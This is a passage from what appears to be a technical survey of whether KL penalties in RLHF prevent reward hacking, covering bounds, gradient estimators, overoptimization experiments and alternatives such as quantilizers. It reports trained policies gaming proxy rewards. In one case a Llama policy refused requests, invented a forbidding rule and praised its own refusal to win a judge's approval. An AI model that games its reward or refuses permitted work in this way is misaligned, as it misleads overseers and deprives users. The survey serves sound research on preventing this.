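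If the policy exactly optimizes the penalized objective, the most extreme concentrations of KL are ruled out, because the earlier limit of 1/β then holds for each training prompt separately. With proxy scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL on any one of these prompts could not exceed 10 nats. This limit applies only where the policy is optimal. On a prompt that training could never have drawn, V is infinite, and the policy's behavior depends on how the network generalizes.

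### An error bound for a finished policy

Tang and colleagues combine reward shift with the errors that come from estimating KL. They consider a developer who takes n prompts, samples m responses to each, and averages r̂ − β·ℓ. Here ℓ is the log ratio ln(π/π0) of a response, clipped so that it always lies between −τ and τ. Their Theorem 1 bounds the difference between this measured average and the true objective, E_π[r*] − β·KL(π‖π0), by the sum of three errors:

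| Error | Bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ)·( √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nm)) ) | More prompts and responses |
| Reward shift | √(1 + χ²) · root-mean-square reward error on the reward data | Better reward data, or data closer to deployment |
| KL clipping | β times the average amount by which \|ℓ\| exceeds τ | A higher τ |

For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 prompts, one response each, β = 0.1, τ = 20 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.15. More evaluation data would reduce this error, but not the errors from reward shift and clipping.

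Theorem 1 treats the policy as fixed, so the n prompts can come from deployment even if the policy was trained on other prompts, provided the developer doesn't use the n prompts to choose the policy. Tang and colleagues prove a second version for developers who do. Under that version, choosing among 100 saved copies of the model raises the sampling error in the example from 0.15 to 0.22.

The χ² divergence in the table compares prompt–response pairs in deployment with those in the reward data. Tang and colleagues show that √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of a prompt part and a policy part. The prompt part is the root mean square, over the reward data, of each prompt's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the reward data. The policy part is the largest √(1 + χ²) between π and π0 on any labeled prompt. If a group of prompts makes up 0.1% of the reward data and 10% of deployment,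 the prompt part is 3.3. A reward error of 0.01 can then grow to 0.033 even if the policy has not changed.

This separation helps with diagnosis, since labeling more of the missing prompts reduces the prompt part without changing the policy part. But the product is fragile as a numerical guarantee. Because 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), a single labeled prompt on which π drifts by 20 nats makes the policy part at least 22,000. The analysis also assumes that π0 generated the reward data. If another policy μ generated them, the policy part has to compare π with μ.

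### What clipping and sampling leave out

Tang and colleagues derive the clipping threshold τ that minimizes their bound. In the example with 10,000 prompts, it clips the roughly 6% of responses with the most extreme log ratios. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but these are often responses that π0 rarely gives, where the penalty was supposed to protect against reward errors.

Clipping removes that protection because it limits the penalty for moving away from π0. At β = 0.1 and τ = 20, a policy that always gives one overrated response receives a penalty of at most 2 units of reward, however rare the response is under π0. With the exact KL, the penalty for a response of probability 10⁻⁴⁶ would be 10.6. Under the clipped penalty, the policy gains by always giving any response that the reward model overrates by more than 2.

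Sampling can also hide part of the KL. Training software can't sum over every possible response, so it averages log ratios over sampled responses. Suppose π gives a certain response with probability 0.001 and π0 gives it with probability 10⁻⁴⁶. The true KL is 0.098 nats. A batch of 256 responses has a 77% chance of not including this response, in which case the estimate is −0.001. If the batch includes it once, the estimate is 0.39. A controller that lowers β whenever measured KL is below its target will usually loosen the penalty in this case.

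Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise without adding bias. At each position in a sampled response, their estimator computes the exact KL between the two policies' next-token distributions, so it registers a rare token that π has made more likely even if the sample doesn't contain it. In their tests on movie reviews, this gave steadier estimates and more stable training. It still can't measure divergence that occurs only after a rare token unless a sample contains that token.

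### When training follows the wrong gradient

Training also needs the gradient of the KL divergence, meaning how it changes as the model's parameters change. A correct estimate of KL does not guarantee a correct gradient. Practitioners mostly use two estimators for a sampled response:

K1 = ln(π/π0), and K3 = ln(π/π0) + π0/π − 1.

Both estimators average to the true KL because π0/π averages to 1 over responses sampled from π. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, but Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded.

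InstructGPT and other early systems subtracted the KL estimate from the reward. Many newer systems add it to the training loss and differentiate it, a practice that GRPO popularized. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that this gives the wrong gradient. KL depends on the parameters through both the log ratio and which responses the policy samples, but differentiating the estimate captures only the first. With K1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. With K3, it averages to the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π0‖π).

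The reversed divergence is large when π stops giving responses that π0 often gives, but it hardly changes when π starts giving responses that π0 almost never gives. If π gives responses in a rare region S with probability q and otherwise behaves like π0, KL(π0‖π) is close to −ln(1 − q), which doesn't depend on how rare S was. In the earlier threshold example, where responses in S scored 1.5 more than ordinary ones, the optimal q is therefore close to 1 − β/1.5.

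| Reference probability of S | β | S under the intended penalty | S under the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0.18% | 87% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 77% | 93% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 0.0003% | 93% |

The individual updates differ too. The correct gradient lowers the probability of a sampled response with a strength of ln(π/π0), which is 13.8 for a response that has become a million times more likely. Differentiating K3 gives a strength of 1 − π0/π, which never exceeds 1. A run that never samples a response from S will not reach the optimum in the table, but once it finds such responses, their rarity under π0 no longer limits how likely they can become.

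The table treats a response as a single choice. When a response has many tokens, software usually applies K3 to each token, and Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. The open-source training library verl also caps each token's K3 estimate at 10, so a token that has become 60,000 times more likely gets the same penalty as one that has become a billion times more likely.

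Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared these choices by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. Subtracting K1 from the reward, the only correct option of the four, trained stably. Adding K1 to the loss often made training unstable, and subtracting K3 from the reward made it collapse. Adding K3 to the loss was stable but gave less accurate models. At β = 0.05, the correct option's accuracy was higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. These tests measured accuracy with a reliable reward, so they don't show how much reward hacking the wrong gradient causes.

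Correcting the gradient is simple. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a verl option that keeps K3's value but replaces its gradient with a correct one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies K3 by a factor that always equals 1 but whose gradient supplies the missing term. Both corrections assume that the samples come from the current policy. Large training runs often learn from responses from a slightly older version of the policy, and Shah and colleagues point out that none of the four options is exactly right in that case.

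### Per token, per response and over many steps

The KL of a whole response is the sum of the next-token KLs along it, averaged over π's responses. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. At 100 nats, π can draw all its responses from a region that π0 reaches with probability about 10⁻⁴³. Using a per-token figure in a bound therefore requires multiplying it by the response length first.

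A low average KL per token also doesn't mean that responses are similar to π0's. A policy can accumulate 10 nats of KL on an unusual opening, such as agreeing to a request π0 would refuse, and then continue exactly as π0 would after that opening. Over 10,000 tokens this averages 0.001 nats per token, although the whole response is different.

For the same reason, the penalty for a token should include the later divergence it leads to. A loss that sums separate next-token penalties ignores this effect, and Tang and Munos call its gradient partial at best. Their correction weights each token's update by the log ratios of that token and all later ones.

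The same sum applies to a model that acts in an environment, such as one that browses the web. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel from the density ratio and only the model's own choices add to the KL. But there can be very many choices, and at 0.1 nats per action, 1,000 actions add up to 100 nats. Small differences in each action can also lead to very different situations, and some methods directly constrain how much the situations differ.

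Observations now take the role of prompts, and their distribution can shift in the same way. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining KL as the maximum over every sequence of observations the model might receive. A KL budget defined this way holds in any environment, but it is far stricter than a budget on the average over training data, and sampling cannot verify it.

### When the reference policy is a learned imitator

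So far π0 has been the standard of comparison. A language model's reference policy imitates the people whose text it learned from, and a developer may trust those people never to do certain things. Cohen and colleagues ask the more demanding question of whether keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy also keeps it close to those people.

They study an idealized agent that acts and observes over one long lifetime, and make four assumptions:

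- Trusted people choose the first k actions.
- The reference policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable policy the people might be following, gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, and updates on what the people do.
- The agent maximizes an imperfect utility function, and achieving nearly the maximum is dangerous.
- At some point after the people's actions, an event occurs that has never happened before.

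Their Theorem 1 states that, for any utility below the maximum, some policy exceeds it while staying within a fixed KL of the imitator. That limit depends on a constant and on the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the utility function, the event, and a number combining the target utility with the probability of the history so far. It does not depend on k or on how long the agent then acts.

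The proof pairs every explanation of the people's behavior with a second one that predicts the same behavior until the new event occurs and pursuit of the utility function afterwards. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second explanation has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the first. Since the event has never happened, both fit the data equally well, and observing the people for longer doesn't change the ratio. After the event, the imitator therefore assigns the switch a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). A policy that always switches has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ relative to the imitator, so its KL is at most Δ·ln 2 nats.

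More data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event not yet seen takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an unseen event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that we can't rely on more training data to make a large KL budget safe over a long lifetime, but it doesn't show that 10 nats is too large for an ordinary response. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small but don't give its value, and it has to include the length of a program that searches through possible policies. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, which an agent would accumulate in about 69,000 actions at 0.01 nats per action.

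Their experiment tests part of this argument on a real language model. The agent plays a teacher talking to a student, and the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, serves as both the student and the reference policy. The reward is the sum of a sentiment classifier's scores for the student's replies. The researchers built the agent's network so that its KL over a whole 256-token episode could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats, rather than using a penalty, so the result doesn't come from a badly estimated KL.

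With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Short turns also allowed more replies, and hence more reward, per episode. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns, after which the base model assigned high probability to further silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used this strategy only part of the time. When another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

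Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL.

They also argue that the agent was further from real teachers than from the base model. An always-silent policy can be within 10 nats of the base model only if the base model is silent in at least one in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student that often, but this is a judgment about training data they did not examine. They acknowledge that Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and that the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing policies tend to have short descriptions. The experiment does show that an ordinary KL budget allows behavior to which an imitator assigns too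 much probability. That behavior is reward hacking if one accepts GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences as the true reward.

The identity for the reward data also applies with the trusted people's policy in place of μ. It shows that an imitator π0 is a safe reference if it never gives an action more probability than the people do, because a KL budget then carries over in full. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that meets this condition with high probability, provided that the people's true policy is among its candidate policies. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible candidate assigns.

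Where the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. It needs help less often over time. But the method requires comparing an enormous number of candidate policies, and no one yet knows how to approximate it for a language model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse the obvious substitute, a small ensemble of models, where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out the candidate that matters.

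## Do KL penalties prevent reward hacking in experiments?

A single run in which the policy hacks its reward despite a KL penalty refutes the claim that such penalties always prevent hacking, but no number of successful runs can prove that claim. After 100 runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of similar runs would fail, and runs with other prompts or reward models might fail more often. Failures don't contradict the bounds derived earlier, because those bounds rarely rule out a loss of true reward at the KL values that training usually reaches. Experiments can measure how much true reward policies gain or lose at those values, and whether the penalty makes a difference.

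### How true reward changes with KL

Tracking true reward throughout training would take many human labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and measured the gold score during optimization.

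One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and the best of 30,000 had a good gold score again. Averaged over many questions, though, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls. With s for the square root of KL, and scores shifted so that π0 averages zero, the fitted curves are

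best-of-n: gold gain = s·(a − b·s)

PPO: gold gain = s·(a − b·ln s)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats. They warn that the PPO formula probably fails near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve peaks at s = a/(2b) and returns to zero at s = a/b, which is four times the KL of the peak. The PPO curve peaks at s = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues call the whole decline overoptimization, but reward hacking as defined here begins only when the gold score falls below that of π0. A best-of-n curve that peaked at 6 nats would not fall to π0's score until 24 nats, which would take about 70 billion samples per question.

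Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so their curves peaked at a higher KL. Policy size hardly mattered, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A safe KL budget therefore depends on the reward model. To find it from these curves, a developer has to measure true reward, because a and b come from gold scores.

At high KL, the gap between proxy and gold scores for best-of-n has roughly the same form as the bound for sub-gamma errors. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for proxy scores, but at high KL these grew roughly in proportion to √KL. Subtracting the gold curve leaves one term proportional to √KL and another proportional to KL. A sub-Gaussian bound has only the √KL term. That bound still holds over a limited range of KL if σ is large enough, but a developer who estimated σ from the gap at low KL would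 underestimate the gap at high KL.

As shown earlier, independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model slows the gain in true reward without reversing it, so it can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses that differ from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping.

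Fresh labels should therefore delay the decline. Suppose a developer splits training into k rounds and fits a new reward model before each, that a and b stay the same, and that √KL adds up across rounds. The PPO formula gains an extra b·s·ln k, and the peak moves to a KL k² times as large. Four rounds would move it from 10 nats to 160. Gao and colleagues derived the extra term but did not test it, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds are very short.

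Similar curves appear in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the PPO formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length changed the relationship between KL and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization.

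### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty, letting KL grow as training continued. In a separate test, they varied the penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made training level off at a lower KL, but at any given KL, the gold score was the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues describe the penalty's effect as equivalent to early stopping.

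The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged, so the extra proxy reward was all error and widened the gap between the two scores. This fits the earlier analysis, in which the optimal policy uses each nat of KL where it adds the most proxy reward, whether or not that reward is genuine. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and they don't know why this indirect limit led to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

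KL is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and its performance improved and then declined at higher KL. A KL limit that is safe for PPO could therefore be too loose for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can increase KL through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially with little KL.

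### A penalty sweep with a language model as the judge

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight language model, as the gold judge. They had it score responses from 0 to 9 and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. The largest judge that scored responses without first writing out its reasoning was based on Qwen3-14B. Its agreement with the gold judge on held-out responses was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

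Despite that accuracy, every policy trained with a judge of this kind hacked the reward severely by the end of training, whatever the judge's size. Most reached the highest possible score from the training judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline.

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies hacked the reward in a similar way, which refutes any general claim that an ordinary KL penalty is enough to prevent hacking.

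Liu and colleagues' comparison of penalty weights does not show that a strict limit on KL would have failed, because even the largest weight may have allowed a great deal of drift. They trained with GRPO, which divides the score differences between a prompt's sampled responses by the standard deviation of those scores. If that standard deviation is 0.5 points, the division doubles the differences, which has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β. A weight of 0.1 then subtracts only 0.05 points per nat, so a policy that gains 5 points can drift 100 nats before the penalty cancels the gain.

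Liu and colleagues may also have weakened the penalty by putting the KL term in the training loss, where the common estimators give the wrong gradient. They write that policies in the sweep with KL weights larger than 0.01 reached high scores from the training judge, although larger weights should make high scores harder to reach. If they meant smaller weights, the stronger penalties held down the training judge's scores but still did not protect the gold score.

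In another of their experiments, judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies with very high gold scores, apparently without reward hacking. But when the researchers read the output, they found that a Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. All 100 responses they inspected did this. The policy also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with a different model as judge. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't test whether one would have helped. They do show that a high gold score can't prove success, because the gold judge is itself a proxy that a policy can exploit without training on its scores.

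### When the reference policy's errors stay in proportion

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, consider an automatic checker that scores each response 0 or 1 and accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. All accepted answers have the same reward, so the optimal policy π_β multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio of wrong to correct answers among them therefore stays the same as under π0, whatever β is.

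Suppose π0 gives the correct answer with probability 0.20, a wrong answer that the checker accepts with probability 0.05, and a rejected answer otherwise. At β = 0.5, exp(r̂/β) is 7.4 for accepted answers and 1 for rejected ones. After rescaling, the correct answer has probability 0.57 and the accepted wrong answer has probability 0.14, so their ratio is still four to one. As β approaches zero, these probabilities approach 0.80 and 0.20.

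The proposition implies that true reward, measured here by accuracy, can't fall below π0's on any prompt at the exact optimum, because the correct answer always gets the largest factor. But this holds only if the checker never rejects a correct answer, and it does not extend to reward models that score some wrong answers above correct ones. The accepted wrong answer also becomes more common, as in the example, and the policy's accuracy can't exceed the share of π0's accepted answers that are correct.

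Li and colleagues compared this prediction with real training in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A network with 101,706 parameters learned to multiply single digits, with 64 problems and 100 possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the network's accuracy was 0.441, and an average of 12.8% of accepted answers per problem were wrong.

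When each problem had a different wrong answer that the checker accepted, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of these answers to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. The network used the same weights for all 64 problems, so when the checker rejected an answer on 63 of them, training also made that answer less likely on the remaining one. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the results no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer.

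In a separate set of runs in this setting, a penalty with β = 0.3 restored the wrong share to its original level. This preserved mistakes that training would otherwise have removed and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Tuning β could not recover the difference, because the proposition implies that with an original wrong share of about 13%, the exact optimum has an accuracy of at most about 0.87 at any β.

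When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, training on any of them did not lower that answer's probability. With plain gradient descent and no penalty, the network learned to give this answer to every problem. The checker accepted 98.7% of the network's answers, but the network's accuracy fell from 0.441 to zero, which is complete reward hacking. The exact KL-regularized optimum would have prevented this at any β, since its accuracy is always above that of π0. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when π0's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

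That conclusion about when the penalty helps is a prediction from the proposition. Li and colleagues' penalty sweep used a different optimizer, Adam, and a learning rate at which a shared wrong answer had little effect on average. The final wrong share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. At three times that learning rate, the wrong share ended an average of 60 percentage points above its starting level. So whether the penalty would help depended on the optimizer and step size as well as the reward. In a language model, a shared error would be a kind of mistake rather than one identical string, and Li and colleagues have not tested that case.

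### Where a tighter limit helped

Some evidence links large drift to reward hacking. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot behavior. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it spun the arm and succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The reward model scored the spinning policy far higher than the successful one. Including irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, worsened performance and produced a much larger KL between the behavior in the reward data and the behavior after training. But Tien and colleagues measured KL without limiting it, so their results don't show that limiting it would have improved the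 policy.

The early stopping that Gao and colleagues observed does limit hacking. If an unpenalized run would continue past the peak in true reward, a penalty that makes it level off near the peak preserves most of that reward. But the penalty doesn't produce a better policy than stopping the unpenalized run at that point would. A strict KL limit also helped in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where tightening it from 20 nats to 10 made the simulated teacher's silence less frequent but did not eliminate it.

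Success also depends on what π0 can already do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* credits KL penalties in language models with producing good policies from flawed rewards if the reference policy is good enough. However, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a penalty forces a trade-off between average return and the probability of bad outputs. The optimal policy π_β gives nonzero probability to every response that π0 can give, so eliminating any of them moves the policy away from the optimum.

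A penalty that helps early in training can become too strict later. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed penalty coefficient β with a schedule that divides β by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. The schedule did notably better than the fixed penalty, but not as well as periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one.

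### Who still uses the penalty

The penalty remains standard in descriptions of RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a typical part of the method, used because the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* also calls it common in practice, and lists stabilizing results and keeping the text fluent as further purposes. This agrees with Lambert's account, in which the main exceptions are long runs on reasoning problems.

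*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as no longer the only practical recipe. It cites Hu and colleagues (2025), who improved reasoning using ordinary PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL term. It also calls KL regularization a last-resort hedge, because the penalty limits how far a policy can follow a flawed reward but does not correct the reward.

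Developers omit the penalty for different reasons. With rule-based rewards, the usual reason is that there is less error to exploit, although the checker in the multiplication experiment shows that even simple rules can be exploited. Liu and colleagues had not seen the penalty improve performance, so they omitted it by default when they trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B against learned judges, where hacking was severe. They omitted it for the same reason when training their reasoning judges. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement-learning experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

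## Which other constraints on the policy give a stronger guarantee?

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so a policy can make rare responses much more likely while staying within a modest KL limit. A stronger guarantee requires limiting the density ratios directly, penalizing large ones more heavily, or shrinking the rewards that favor them.

### A cap on the density ratio

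Suppose no response becomes more than C times as likely as it was under the reference policy π0. Multiplying π(y|x) ≤ C·π0(y|x) by the size of the reward error and adding up over responses gives

E_π[|e|] ≤ C·E_π0[|e|].

This bound needs no assumption about the largest error or the tails of the error distribution. If C is at least 2 and the proxy reward has not fallen, it also limits the true-reward loss to (C − 1)·E_π0[|e|], because the density ratio minus one lies between −1 and C − 1.

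For the earlier reward model, whose errors average 0.001 under π0, a KL budget of 1 nat allowed the average error to reach 0.22. Capping the probability ratio π/π0 at 2.72 also keeps KL within 1 nat, but it limits the average error to 0.0027.

If π0 reaches a region with probability 10⁻⁶, a cap of 100 limits the trained policy's probability of reaching it to 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. The cap implies a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but a KL budget of 4.6 nats alone would allow a probability of 38%. The cap also limits the average error when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example where the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, some policies raised the average error by 15 at a KL of 0.0003 nats. With a cap of 100, the worst policy produces only the 1% of π0's responses with the largest errors, and its average error is 7.0, compared with 1.5 under π0.

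A cap on the ratio of the trained policy's response probabilities to π0's that holds on every prompt still holds when the prompts change, unlike a limit on average KL. But the average error under π0 may be larger on the new prompts, and the trained policy's average error can be as large as that error multiplied by the cap. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the reference policy. If π0 gives a harmful response 1% of the time, a cap of 100 allows the trained policy to give it every time.

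The cap also applies to good responses, so an excellent response with probability 10⁻⁶ under π0 can't rise above 10⁻⁴. The loss is smaller when good responses are more common. If the proxy reward is normally distributed under π0, the best policy under a cap of 100 raises its mean by 2.67 standard deviations. The best policy within a KL divergence of 4.6 nats raises it by 3.03, so the cap loses about an eighth of the gain.

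### Quantilizers and best-of-n

If a cap stops the policy from giving any response more than C times its probability under π0, the policy with the highest proxy reward gives the top-scoring responses C times their original probability until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as sampling from the top 1/C of π0's responses. Taylor proposed this method in 2016 and called it a quantilizer, and *Correlated Proxies* lists it among the alternatives to the usual regularization. A developer may not know which responses are harmful but may trust that π0 seldom gives them. Whatever the harm of each response, as long as none is negative, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most C times that of π0.

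In the earlier threshold example, the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1 gave responses in the overrated region S 77% of the time. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% gives them 0.01% of the time. This rate would be the same if their score were 2,000 instead of 2, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking of responses.

Drawing n responses from π0 and choosing at random among the k with the highest scores approximates a quantilizer. A response y appears n·π0(y|x) times on average among the n draws, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of selection, so the density ratio is at most n/k. Best-of-n is the case k = 1, where the cap is n. With n = 16, responses from a region of probability 10⁻⁶ under π0 are therefore selected at most 0.0016% of the time. The KL divergence of best-of-16 from π0 is at most 1.8 nats, and a constraint that only limited KL to that value would allow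 such responses about 17% of the time.

Neither method guarantees that true reward will improve. In the earlier example with three responses, where the proxy scores C highest but people want B, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% always gives C, and true reward falls from 0.10 to zero. The policy stays within the cap of 10, but the reward error is too common for that cap to make it harmless. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the gold score under best-of-n eventually declined, although the cap of n held throughout.

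The protection also weakens when a system makes many selections. Choosing from the top 1% once gives a cap of 100, but doing so at each of ten steps gives a cap of 10²⁰ on the whole sequence. Even a cap of 1.01 on every token allows a 1,000-token response to become 21,000 times more likely. Best-of-n avoids this for single responses by selecting whole responses, but it requires n samples for each answer. Training a network to imitate the selected responses removes that requirement, but the network is not guaranteed to stay within the cap.

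A developer can cap the density ratio after training. The system draws a response from π, keeps it with probability min(1, C·π0/π), and otherwise answers with a fresh sample from π0. Kept responses contribute at most C times their reference probability, and the fallback adds at most one more multiple of it, so the density ratio never exceeds C + 1. This method needs no divergence estimate, because the developer can compute the probability of any given response under both models. But a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from π0 has a typical density ratio of about 22,000. With C = 100, the system would keep such a response about once in 220 attempts and would lose most of what training gained.

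### Clipping the reward

Bounding the proxy reward also limits density ratios if training reaches the KL-regularized optimum π_β. If scores for a prompt span a range B, no response can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. Bounding the reward keeps the optimum finite even for a heavy-tailed reward model, but the limit on density ratios is loose unless B is close to β. At β = 0.1, limiting the ratio to 100 requires a range of 0.46.

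A ceiling on the reward model's scores works much better if π0's responses often reach it. Suppose they reach it with probability q. The normalizing sum Z is then at least q·exp(ceiling/β), so no density ratio can exceed 1/q, however small β is. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the responses at the ceiling, in the same proportions as under π0, and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

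In the threshold example, the effect of clipping depends heavily on the ceiling. A ceiling of 1 cuts the advantage of S over ordinary responses from 1.5 to 0.5, which reduces its share at β = 0.1 from 77% to 0.015%. But at β = 0.03, S still has a 94% share, because only S reaches the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.5, S has no advantage at any β.

Clipping gives every response above the ceiling the same score, so training cannot favor the best responses over the merely good ones. It also does not correct errors in scores below the ceiling. The ceiling has to be set separately for each prompt because the absolute level of a learned score is arbitrary. Setting it requires enough samples from π0 to estimate the score that the chosen fraction of responses reaches. If that fraction is one in 100, this takes several hundred samples per prompt.

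### A lower bound on true gain from correlation

Limiting the chi-squared (χ²) divergence is a softer alternative to capping the density ratio. A cap of C implies a χ² of at most C − 1, while a limit on χ² allows some large density ratios if they occur rarely enough. Limiting χ² also leads to a guarantee about improvement, which the caps lack.

*Correlated Proxies* assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation κ under π0. Rescale each reward by subtracting its average under π0 and dividing by its standard deviation, and call the results ẑ for the proxy and z* for the true reward. Both then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under π0, and the variance of ẑ − κz* is 1 + κ² − 2κ², or 1 − κ². Since the density ratio w has variance χ² under π0, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

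E_π[ẑ − κz*] = E_π0[(w − 1)(ẑ − κz*)] ≤ √( (1 − κ²)·χ² ).

Solving for the true reward gives the theorem:

true gain / SD_π0(r*) ≥ (1/κ)·( proxy gain / SD_π0(r̂) − √( (1 − κ²)·χ² ) ).

The right side is zero at π0, so a policy that maximizes it has at least as much true reward as π0, and reward hacking cannot occur. The required penalty is √χ² multiplied by SD_π0(r̂)·√(1 − κ²), so the penalty is weaker for a better proxy.

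The condition on κ excludes cases where π0 often gives the overrated responses. The correlation under π0 is −0.43 in Wahi's example of reward hacking with five responses, and it is also negative in the example with three responses. A developer who measured the correlation would have rejected both proxies before training.

The larger κ is, the further the policy can be optimized with a guaranteed gain in true reward. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed under π0 and the policy is the KL-regularized optimum. With κ = 0.9, the lower bound is positive up to a KL divergence of 1.4 nats. At 0.5 nats, it guarantees a true gain of 0.48 standard deviations, whereas the actual gain would be 0.90 if the two rewards were jointly normal. At 2 nats, χ² has grown to 54 and the bound no longer rules out a loss. With κ = 0.5, the bound is positive only up to 0.27 nats.

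For every κ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy raises the lower bound above zero. Maximizing the bound then returns π0 or another policy whose bound is zero. They rely on experiments to argue that improvement is usually possible.

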